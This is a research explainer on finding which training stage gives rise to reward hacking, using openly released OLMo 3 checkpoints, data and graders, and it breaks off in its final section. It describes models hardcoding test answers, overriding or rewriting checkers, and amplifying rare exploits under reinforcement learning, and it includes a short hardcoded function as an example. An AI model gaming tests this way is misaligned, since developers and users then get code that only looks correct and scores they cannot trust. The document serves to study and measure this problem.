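# Open model families with released intermediate checkpoints for studying where reward hacking arises

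## What is reward hacking, and when in training could it start?

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score from its training signal without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a flaw, training also makes behaviour that exploits the flaw more likely. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit.

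Language models go through several stages of training before release, and reward hacking could start at any of them. Some developers publish the model as it stood after each stage, so outside researchers can run the same test on each version and look for where the behaviour first appears. To do this, they need a definition of reward hacking that they can apply to a single answer, and they need to know what each stage does to a model.

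### Proxy reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It separates the proxy reward, which is the score the grader gives, from the true reward, which is the score a correct judgement of the task would give. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one such rule. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

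J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. In other words, a move from π to π′ looks like progress to the grader and is a step backwards in fact.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean, all equally valuable to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1, and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the second plan leaves more of the house clean. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy puts no pair of plans in the wrong order, so it is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen. But they prove that once randomised policies are included, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every usable grader therefore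 puts some pair of behaviours in the wrong order. The definition does not cover whether training ever reaches that pair.

In programming the gap is easy to see. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the model can read two tests: the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 6, and the list 5, 7 should give 0. This program passes both:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
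    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 6
    return 0
```

It also returns 0 for the list 2, 8, where the right answer is 10. A grader that runs only the visible tests gives it full marks, so the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Programmers call this hardcoding. Hidden tests, which the model cannot read, usually expose it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a single rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The exploit rate is the share of rollouts that are hacks. In the paper's environment, the model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both, so it can rewrite the test to pass every time. Corrupting the grader is often called reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward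 hacking. On ordinary coding tasks, the rule can also count honest attempts as hacks, because a program with a bug that the visible tests miss also has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

A stricter definition compares whole policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves it with lower true reward than a reference policy. In its traffic example, autonomous cars raise the average speed on a motorway by blocking the on-ramps, and the result is worse than typical human driving. By this definition, a coding model that solves more problems than before and hardcodes the rest is not reward hacking, because its true reward has gone up. Models usually grow more capable from one training stage to the next, so this definition could miss a large rise in hardcoding that the count per rollout would catch.

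### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. A stage comparison runs the same test on checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training. OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through a fairly typical sequence of stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

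Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. OLMo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web pages and academic PDFs. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining contains broad knowledge and can continue a text in many styles, but it does not reliably answer requests. It may also contain information about how to cheat a test suite, if the training text explained it.

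Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. OLMo 3 was trained on 100 billion more tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then, in a shorter run, on long documents. The developers included instructions and worked reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. The result is the base model, the version before any training to act as an assistant. Such a base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so it is not a blank starting point.

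Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The examples often come from another model, which is called distillation. The OLMo 3 team, for instance, generated many of the responses for its reasoning version with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A checkpoint taken after SFT will have picked up the shortcuts in its examples as well as the methods.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without running a grader during training. For the OLMo 3 reasoning model, a large Qwen model wrote the better responses and a very small Qwen model wrote the worse ones. The checkpoint after DPO tends to show whatever traits distinguish the better responses from the worse ones, whether or not the developers had those traits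 in mind.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is where a grader enters directly. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the method under that name. Earlier practice scored responses with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR puts a checking program in its place and maximises, on average,

v(x, y) − β · KL.

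Here v(x, y) is a fixed positive reward if response y to prompt x passes the check and 0 if it fails. The KL penalty is β times KL, where KL measures how far the model's output distribution has drifted from that of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The checks in Tülu 3 covered mathematical answers and instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. OLMo 3 added code, where the grader runs test cases and the reward is either the fraction passed or 1 only if all of them pass. The hardcoded function above defeats this kind of grader. A checkpoint saved after RLVR reflects whatever the model's own successful attempts had in common.

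The usual RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced; Tülu 3 had used an older one, PPO. For each prompt, the model produces a group of rollouts, and the grader scores them all. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a response counts as good only relative to the others for the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Suppose eight rollouts attempt a hard problem, and seven fail honestly while one passes by hardcoding. The average reward is 1/8, the hack's reward is 7/8 above it, and the update favours the hack. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. OLMo 3 drops both the division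 by the standard deviation and the KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, the model is freer to move away from its starting point.

### Four possible sources

A model could learn about exploits during pretraining or midtraining. Public text contains practical know-how, such as ways to override a test function, and claims about how AI systems behave. The claims are harder to spot as a risk because they don't demonstrate any exploits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied such claims on their own by using synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles to give it a piece of knowledge or a belief. One set of articles described a Claude that often hacks its rewards, and another described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

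A model could also learn exploits from its SFT data. Developers who distil from a stronger model commonly keep only the solutions that pass the tests, which removes failed attempts but keeps successful hacks. The student model then learns the exploit as an ordinary way to solve the problem, without needing to be rewarded for it. Khalifa and colleagues built their environment largely to find out whether reward hacking comes purely from RL or is already learned during SFT.

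Reward hacking could also start in preference training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes how a model can learn to please the reward model or the human raters instead of doing the task. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, link this weakness to the field's move towards verifiable rewards, which tolerate much longer training. DPO has no live reward model to exploit, but its preference pairs can reflect a judge's blind spots. If raters who never run the code prefer tidy programs with confident explanations, the model learns to write more of both. This is still some way from hardcoding a test, and whether it makes the model more likely to cheat a checker is an empirical question. DPO on pairs chosen for other reasons, as in OLMo 3, may have no such effect.

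Finally, the model could discover an exploit during RL. SFT and DPO normally use data that the developers prepared beforehand. GRPO trains on the current model's own attempts, so the model can find by chance a trick that no example contained, score well with it and use it more often. *SimHack* (2026) tracks this growth by measuring the fraction of rollouts that hack at each training step, and marks the onset of dominant hacking at the first step where that fraction reaches one half. It describes a training run by the starting model, the order and choice of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate.

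The starting model belongs on that list because RL can reinforce only behavior the model already produces occasionally. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 rollouts. If a model hacks once in a thousand attempts, and attempts are independent, a group contains a hack about 6% of the time, and a hundred groups will almost certainly contain at least one. At one in a million, the chance over a hundred groups is under 1%. Earlier training that raises the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand would hardly show up in a test of the checkpoint, but it could determine whether the exploit turns up early or late in RL.

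The four sources can also work together. A model might read about an exploit in pretraining, become slightly more inclined to use it in SFT, and then start using it routinely in RL. The knowledge, the inclination and the widespread use would then each have started at a different stage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which concerns models that run code and edit files, also raises the possibility that RL merely coincides with other changes, such as greater skill, that make exploits easier to find.

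### Why the source matters

The fix for reward hacking depends on where it starts. If it comes from knowledge gained in pretraining, developers can filter the text or add documents that describe better conduct. If the model copied exploits in SFT, they can clean up the demonstrations by checking the teacher's solutions against something stricter than the tests they passed. If the problem comes from preference training, they can review the preference pairs and whoever judged them. If the model discovered exploits in RL, they can improve the graders, for instance by adding hidden tests and using files that the model cannot edit.

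Misdiagnosing where reward hacking began can waste effort on the wrong repair. Fixing one grader removes the reward for one exploit, but a model that learned to cheat by imitation may try again when another grader is flawed. Clean demonstrations do little good if the model keeps rediscovering the same exploit during RL. The repairs also differ greatly in the compute they need, since repeating post-training takes far less than repeating base training. Ettinger and colleagues report that base training of the larger OLMo 3 model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, while its post-training (SFT, DPO and RL together) took about nine.

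### Why outside researchers need open releases

Developers of the most capable models generally release only the final version, usually through an interface that returns only text. Outsiders can measure that version's exploit rate but can't run the same test on the model from before RL. Post-training data is also scarce: Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, developers had not released it for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

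Downloadable weights are not enough for studying where reward hacking starts, because the model may already have been trained with RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to induce reward hacking through RL and chose older models, from late 2024, to do so. After DeepSeek-R1, the major model families began to include RL in their standard training, and behaviors learned in that training could carry over into the experiment or mask new ones.

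Open releases fall into two kinds. A weights-only release provides a model that anyone can run, inspect and train further, but not its training data or intermediate checkpoints. A fully open release provides the weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin and Apertus as fully open, along with OLMo. Some weights-only developers also publish a base model, so a researcher can compare the model before and after post-training. If the exploit rate is higher afterward, the researcher still cannot tell whether SFT, preference training or RL raised it, and has no training data to search for the exploit.

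## What must a comparison of checkpoints show to locate the source?

A stage comparison shows where the exploit rate rises, but the rise can come later than its cause. Knowledge from pretraining may show only after SFT has taught the model to answer requests, and a habit from SFT may be too rare for any test to detect until RL makes it common. To locate the source, a comparison has to distinguish between these possibilities, which usually requires more than one number per checkpoint.

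### What each source would leave behind

The table gives the pattern to expect if only one source were at work.

| Source | Exploit rate across checkpoints | Other evidence to look for | What could produce the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or midtraining text | Above zero in the base model, or rising as soon as the model can follow the task format | Matching text in the corpus; a base model that identifies the flaw when asked | SFT examples that contain the exploit |
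| SFT examples | Jump between the base model and the SFT checkpoint | Hacks in the training examples, in the same form as the model's own | Knowledge from pretraining that the base model could not express |
| Preference pairs | Jump between the SFT and DPO checkpoints | Preferred responses that contain the exploit, or something close to it, more often than rejected ones | Greater skill, so that hacks which used to fail now work |
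| Discovery in RL | Near zero before RL, then a rise that speeds up during RL | First hacks in the rollout logs, in a form absent from earlier data | A rare habit from pretraining or SFT that RL amplifies |

If the exploit rate is near zero in the base model and clearly higher after SFT, either the SFT examples taught the exploit, or SFT taught the model to respond in a form that let it use an exploit it had already learned from pretraining text. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning the base model on examples that contain no hacks. If the exploit rate still rises, the model did not need hacks in the SFT data to learn the exploit.

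Checkpoints from within a stage also help if they start early. In the experiment with invented articles about reward hacking, Anthropic tested intermediate checkpoints and found that most of the change in the hacking rate came within the first 64 steps. A developer who saved the model every thousand steps would see the change but not when it happened.

It is hard to tell whether a model discovered a hack during RL or RL amplified an older habit, because the hacking rate starts near zero and climbs in both cases. The form of the hack is one clue. Khalifa and colleagues found that a model with hacks in its SFT data overrode the checker, while a smaller model that learned to hack in RL alone changed the problem. But RL can also replace one form with another. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against a test harness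 with three known flaws and patched two of them partway through. Sixty steps later, between 85% and 91% of the model's hacks used the remaining flaw, depending on which one the researchers had left open. The hacks at the end of RL may therefore differ in form from the first ones. The first successful hacks, which only the rollout logs contain, are better evidence of origin.

### Splitting the exploit rate into three factors

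To exploit a grader on purpose, a model has to notice a flaw, use it and succeed. The exploit rate is then a product:

P(exploit) = P(notices the flaw) × P(uses it, given noticing) × P(succeeds, given use).

Noticing means here only that the model's output identifies the flaw, either in its reasoning or in answer to a question. The middle factor is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether a model is willing to cheat. A training stage can move the three in different directions, as in this invented example:

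| | Notices | Uses, given noticing | Succeeds, given use | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| After RL | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 10.8% |

The exploit rate rose almost elevenfold, even though the model became much less willing to use a flaw it had noticed. The rate rose because the model noticed flaws four times as often and its attempts to exploit them succeeded nine times as often. If willingness had stayed at 0.5, the rate after RL would have been 36%. RL taught the model to understand graders and write working code, and made it less inclined to cheat, but a researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that RL taught it to cheat.

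Each factor needs a separate test. To test noticing, Beigi and colleagues assembled a set of programming problems, each with a candidate solution that might be honest, hacked or simply wrong. They asked every checkpoint whether the solution did the task, whether the grader would accept it and why. Two other language models scored the answers. Because the problems and solutions never changed, any change in the scores had to come from the model.

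The results show why noticing an exploit should be measured separately from using it. The ability to explain an exploit crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 103, and sustained hacking began at about step 164. When they switched an already hacking model to the true reward, its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03, but its recognition score, the share of known hacks for which it gave strong answers to all three questions, stayed near 0.73. Just before they restored the flawed grader, a test of the hack rate alone would have found little hacking. Sustained hacking returned 22 steps after the switch back.

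Direct questions may overstate how often a model notices a flaw, because the question itself can prompt the model to look for one. Reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) tends to understate this. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit recognition revealed by their questions did not appear in the chain of thought. Researchers can report both figures to give a range.

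To measure willingness, a researcher can describe the flaw in the prompt neutrally, without suggesting that the model use it, and count how often the model exploits it. A cruder method is to compare a model's exploit rate when asked to look for exploits with its rate when not asked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to find exploits but differed greatly in how inclined they were to use them, although some of the gap could reflect how often each model noticed flaws unprompted.

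The success factor is the simplest to measure. The researcher tells the model which exploit to use and counts how often it works. In ordinary rollouts, measuring this factor also requires counting failed attempts, which a grader that records only passes will miss. *SimHack* handles this by flagging any solution in which the model has written a harmful test function, whether or not the rest works.

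The product of the three factors equals the exploit rate exactly only if all three describe the same set of rollouts. The tests above change the prompt, so their product is an estimate. Comparing it with the plain exploit rate is a useful check, because a large gap suggests that the prompts themselves changed the behaviour.

The split also leaves out accidental exploits. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* followed GPT-OSS 20B through fine-tuning on exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had no such words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later one. Many of the early exploits seem to have come from poor code that happened to pass. In some, the model may have recognized the exploit without saying so, since the chain of thought often omits such recognition. Researchers should count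 apparent accidents separately, because exploiting a test by accident doesn't show that a model is willing to cheat.

### Why a zero before RL proves little

Suppose a model exploits the grader in 0.05% of rollouts, or one in 2,000. A researcher who samples 400 rollouts will see no exploit with probability

(1 − 0.0005)^400 ≈ 0.82.

So in about four tests out of five, the checkpoint appears to have an exploit rate of zero. If the developer then trains this model with RL for 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, the run produces 51,200 rollouts. Even if the exploit rate never rose, about 26 of these would be exploits, and each could gain a positive advantage if most of the other rollouts in its group failed. In practice the rate would climb as training reinforced the early exploits. Measuring a rate of zero before RL therefore does not show that RL created the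 behaviour.

To exclude an exploit rate of 0.05% at 95% confidence, the researcher needs enough clean rollouts (those without an exploit) that a model with this rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing them all in a row. This takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995), or about 6,000 clean rollouts. In general, n clean rollouts exclude rates above about 3/n, so the 400 clean rollouts exclude only rates above about 0.75%, which is 15 times the true rate.

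In EleutherAI's GPT-OSS experiment, the first checkpoint produced two exploits in around 10,000 attempts. At that rate, a sample of 400 would contain no exploits more than nine times in ten. At the last checkpoint, the model exploited in 61% of attempts, using types of exploit absent from its training set. The model was trained with SFT, so the experiment shows how easily a test can miss a rare behaviour but not how RL amplifies one.

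In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that provides RL training services, had a small Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a single word. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of responses before RL and in 47.7% at step 100. "Copper" rose from 0.31% to half of all responses in 45 steps. The company concludes that no hack is too rare for RL to find, but its data support this only for starting rates down to about 0.16%. That figure is rough, since it could reflect one occurrence in 640 responses. A real exploit is also harder to produce than a word. The experiment does show that RL can amplify a behaviour that a test of a few hundred rollouts would probably miss.

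A low starting rate of hacking does not predict when hacking will become dominant. On programming problems, *SimHack* found that hacking took longer to become dominant in some models with higher starting rates. It also found that sampling more rollouts per prompt can make hacking dominant sooner, which is expected if RL can reinforce a rare exploit only after a rollout contains it.

EleutherAI tried to estimate rare exploit rates with fewer rollouts by using importance sampling. This method starts the model's reasoning with text that leans towards an exploit, counts how often an exploit follows, and corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text by itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The method is designed to find exploits that begin with deliberate reasoning, and most of the early ones did not. The trend in the estimates did predict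 which exploits would become common, but the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on unrelated data. For now, supporting a claim that a checkpoint is clean takes thousands of ordinary rollouts. The baseline for the main SimHack experiments used 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, or about a million in total.

Those rollouts also have to cover many prompts. If an exploit works on only one prompt in 50, a test with 20 prompts will miss it two times in three, however often the researcher repeats each prompt. Difficulty also matters, because a model with an exploit rate of zero on the test tasks may still exploit the harder ones it meets in RL. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had exploit rates of 0% on the standard tasks, but 1.8% and 1.2% respectively on harder versions with the same exploits available.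 Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

Detecting a small difference between checkpoints takes a large sample. Telling an exploit rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 rollouts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The hypothetical jump from 1% to 10.8% would take about 90 rollouts per checkpoint.

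### One stage's effect depends on the stages before it

Let r(k) be the exploit rate after stage k. The difference r(k) − r(k−1) is the effect of stage k on the model that the earlier stages produced, and the same stage could have a different effect on another model. For example, if a developer's SFT data contained hacks, the difference measured for RL is its effect on a model already trained on hacks.

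To find out how two stages interact, a researcher needs a two-by-two design. One SFT dataset is clean, and the other is seeded, meaning that it includes some hacks. The researcher tests each resulting model both before and after RL. Here are invented exploit rates for the four cases:

| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Seeded SFT | 1% | 60% |

An ordinary release contains only one row of this table. If it is the seeded row, a stage comparison will credit RL with a rise of 59 percentage points. The clean row shows that the same RL adds less than half a point when there are no hacks to build on. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

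(60 − 1) − (0.5 − 0.05) = 58.55 points.

Almost all of the rise requires both the seeded data and RL, so no single stage is its source. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested all four combinations of the two, with and without each, on one Qwen model.

Whether two stages interact can also depend on whether rates are compared as ratios or as differences. If the seeded model's rate after RL had been 10%, RL would have multiplied both models' rates by ten, and a researcher comparing ratios would have found no interaction. But RL would still have added 9 percentage points to the seeded model's rate and 0.45 to the clean model's, which is an interaction when measured by differences. A study should therefore report all four rates along with any single measure of interaction.

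The clean and seeded datasets should differ only in the hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, applied the same GRPO training to two models that had learned from different mixtures of SFT examples. The share of hacked answers rose from 56.2% in one and 61.2% in the other to above 97% in both. The paper warns that a different mixture also changes how the model learns during RL, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting share. A better design replaces each hack with an honest solution to the same problem, of similar length and from the same teacher.

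Some developers release an RL-Zero model, which is trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. It is not a substitute for the clean row, because skipping SFT also removes the model's practice in following instructions and formatting answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and this comparison has a related limit because the two models differ in their entire post-training.

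### Errors that look like stage effects

Base models have not learned to take turns in a chat, so one that receives a task in chat format may continue the user's question, write several answers in a row, or leave out the code block that the grader expects. The grader then gives the response a zero, and any exploit in it goes uncounted. After SFT the grader can parse the answers, so the measured exploit rate rises even if the model's inclination to cheat has not changed.

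Testing every checkpoint in both a plain-text format and the chat format reduces this problem. Worked examples in the prompt can also show the base model what an answer looks like, as long as they contain no hacks and are the same for every checkpoint. The researcher should also report how many answers the grader could read and how many passed. Suppose 2% of rollouts are hacks at two checkpoints, while the overall pass rate is 10% at the first and 50% at the second. Hacks then make up 20% of passing answers at the first checkpoint and 4% at the second. The model has become better at the task, and its hack rate has fallen as a share of passing answers but not as a share of all rollouts.

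Most open releases contain only one training run of each stage. Sampling more rollouts from a checkpoint gives a more precise exploit rate for that checkpoint, but doesn't show how much the rate would vary if the developer repeated the training with another random seed. That variation can be large. For eight training recipes, *SimHack* used five runs to predict the median step at which half the rollouts hacked in five other runs of the same recipe. The average error was about 24%, and for one ordering of the prompts it was 45%. *Steering RL Training*, which compared ways of preventing reward hacking during RL, also reports that multiple seeds are critical to judging how well each method works. A comparison based on one run can show what happened to that model, but not whether the stage usually has the same effect.

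The classifier that labels rollouts as hacks makes mistakes as well. If it catches a share s of true hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest rollouts, then a true exploit rate p produces a measured rate of

m = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose 1% of rollouts are hacks both before and after RL, and the classifier catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts before RL and 3% afterwards, because the later model writes odder code. The measured rate then rises from about 1.8% to 3.8%, although the true rate hasn't changed. A researcher who knows the share of hacks caught (s) and the share of honest rollouts wrongly flagged (f) at each checkpoint can recover the true rate from the measured rate (m) as (m − f) / (s − f). At true rates near 0.05%, false alarms would far outnumber real hacks unless f were tiny, so someone has to read every flagged rollout.

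Published audits are often too small for this purpose. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a manual check of 50 flagged runs found three mistakes, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. Even with no misses in 50, up to 6% of unflagged runs could contain exploits, far more than the measured exploit rate of several models in the benchmark. Khalifa and colleagues report that one automated monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to detect a large jump but not a change of a point or two. Auditors should also check each checkpoint separately, without knowing which stage it comes from.

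Adding a second, stricter grader removes the need for some of these judgements. EleutherAI pairs each exploitable checker with a secure one and looks for solutions that pass only the exploitable one. Even so, many of the apparent hacks in one of its RL runs were honest attempts with bugs.

### What a release must contain

Developers could publish most of the material outsiders need for little more than the cost of storage, since they produce it during training anyway. Repeating the training with different seeds is expensive, though. Five repeats of the larger OLMo 3 model's nine-day post-training would take about a month and a half on the same hardware. A developer could instead repeat the training of a smaller model with the same data and graders. SimHack is a useful precedent for keeping records. Its developers plan to release a dataset covering 325 RL runs on two small Qwen models, with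 the text, reward and label of the rollouts at each step.

| Item | What the developer should publish | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stage endpoints | The model after pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO and RL, with the prompt format for each | Finding the stage in which the exploit rate rises |
| Steps within stages | Closely spaced checkpoints early in each stage and wider spacing later | Seeing whether a change is sudden or gradual, and matching it to the data |
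| Data | The full text, SFT examples and preference pairs, in training order, including the rules for filtering them | Searching for exploits and building a clean version of a stage |
| Graders | The code, tests, settings and any reward model used in RL, with a dated record of fixes | Telling which exploits earned reward, and repeating the RL stage |
| Rollouts | The prompts, full responses and rewards from RL, including failed attempts | Finding the first successful exploits and the ones too rare for a test of the checkpoint |
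| Repeat seeds | Several runs of at least SFT and RL from the same starting checkpoint | Separating a stage's usual effect from the chance outcome of one run |

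## What do OLMo, Tülu and other fully open families release?

OLMo 3 comes closest to meeting the checklist. The Allen Institute for AI built it with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B) and released models, data and code from every stage of training. The release has a thinner record of post-training than of pretraining, and it includes no archive of RL rollouts. Several of the released endpoints are averages of other checkpoints, which affects what comparing them can show.

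### The base models

OLMo 3's base training has three stages: pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension, which lets the model handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Pretraining covered 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. Long-context extension added 50 billion tokens at 7B and 100 billion at 32B, about two-thirds of them from the midtraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues released the final model from each stage and all the intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can follow a behaviour through base training in small steps.

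Scores from checkpoints in the middle of pretraining are an unreliable guide to what the model has learned, because the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is still high at that point. To monitor the 32B model, the developers averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and tested the average. A researcher looking for early knowledge of exploits could do the same, since a low score from a single checkpoint might reflect the learning rate rather than a lack of that knowledge.

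The developers also made some of the endpoints by averaging checkpoints. They ran the 32B midtraining twice with different random seeds and merged the results, then merged the last three checkpoints of the long-context run to make the final 32B base model. The Think model's SFT checkpoint is a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. A merged model isn't a step in any single training run, so a difference between the last saved step and the released endpoint may come from the merge alone. On the developers' maths benchmarks, the two midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 and the merged model scored 69.7, so merging changed the score more than changing the seed did.

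Later base checkpoints are sometimes less capable than earlier ones. Long-context extension lowered the 32B model's maths score from 69.7 to 61.4 and the 7B model's from 59.8 to 54.4. If successful exploits became rarer during this stage, the drop in capability could be one reason.

OLMo 3's midtraining data matter most for studying where reward hacking arises. About 8% of the 100-billion-token mix is reasoning traces, mostly written by other models, and another 6% is instructions with responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated one set of traces by working on problems whose answers a Python program can check. The developers kept only the traces that passed, so OLMo 3 learned from text that had passed an automatic check well before its own RL began.

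The developers also tested whether midtraining should include the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. When the data included them, the model kept printing them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grader could no longer parse the answers. The final mix separates messages with blank lines instead. This is one more reason to include a plain-text format when testing the base model.

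### The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero branches

Three kinds of model are derived from the base model: Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering; Instruct models, which answer directly; and the RL-Zero models.

| Branch | Starting point | Training | Released versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Base model | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 7B; 32B as OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 |
| Instruct | Think model after SFT | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 7B; 32B as OLMo 3.1 |
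| RL-Zero | Base model | RLVR only | 7B, with separate models for maths, code, instruction following, general chat and a mix |

Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint because the developers found that this improved Instruct's benchmark scores. The two branches are therefore not fully independent evidence: if both exploit a grader in the same way, they may have learned to do so from the same SFT examples. RL-Zero is more independent because it shares only the base model with them, but it exists only at 7B.

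The developers also chose each checkpoint from several candidates. For SFT and DPO, they tried a range of learning rates, compared benchmark scores, and then informally tested the best candidates by asking them questions. For Instruct, they ran RL on two DPO models and picked the final version by average score, response length and the same informal testing. This selection would tend to remove behaviour the developers noticed and disliked, so a low exploit rate at an endpoint could partly reflect the choice among candidates.

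### Gaps between the endpoints

Fewer intermediate checkpoints are available from post-training than from base training. For DPO on the 32B Think model, users can count on only the final checkpoint. They can measure how much an exploit rate changed during DPO, but not when it changed or which preference pairs the model had seen by then. A well-funded group could realistically rerun the stage, because the data and code are public and the developers' full learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run.

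The lack of rollouts is harder to fix. The OLMo 3 inventory lists models, datasets, code, evaluation tools and training logs, but not the text the models generated during RL. Generating that text took most of the RL compute, about five times as much as updating the weights at 32B and about 14 times as much at 7B. Researchers can sample new attempts from a saved checkpoint to see how it behaves, but this won't recover the first successful hack of the original run.

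A useful archive would have to include rollouts that training discarded. OLMo 3's RL algorithm drops every group in which all the rollouts earn the same reward, because such a group produces no update. If every attempt at a problem passes by exploiting the same flaw, the algorithm drops the whole group, and a log of training batches alone would not show the hack on that problem.

An earlier filter could also hide hacks. Before RL on the 7B Think model, the developers sampled eight attempts at each prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed prompts that the model passed at least six times. They wanted to remove easy problems, but this filter would also remove problems that the model could already hack reliably. They reused the filtered set for the 32B model.

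RL-Zero-Code, the version trained on programming problems, has public checkpoints from within RL. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used five of its step branches, which are versions saved under separate names in the model's repository and span 2,400 RL steps. The paper calls these branches "collision-free" without defining the term. It also excludes one model from Pythia, an older open family, because its checkpoints contain duplicate weights, so the term may mean that no two of the five branches hold the same weights. It is safer to compare the weight files before treating differently named branches as separate points in training.

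Even if all five checkpoints are sound and evenly spaced, they would be about 600 steps apart. Beigi and colleagues' model learned to explain its exploit and began hacking steadily within the first 200 steps, so both events would have fallen between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Outsiders have filled one gap in SFT by rerunning its first 100 steps for the 32B Think model. They used the Allen Institute's prepared data in the original order and saved the model at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The checkpoints are in cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were made to study when the model starts to mention that it may be undergoing a test, but researchers could also use them to test for exploits. Such closely spaced checkpoints are useful because a behaviour can change within a few dozen steps, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on articles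 about reward hacking. However, they come from a different run, so their weights may not match the original model's at the same steps.

### Two natural comparisons

The simplest way to study the effect of more RL is to compare OLMo 3 Think 32B with OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, because few public pairs of models differ so little. After the first release, the developers continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, taking it from 750 steps to 2,300. They kept the same algorithm, graders and prompts, and the additional steps repeated prompts the model had already seen.

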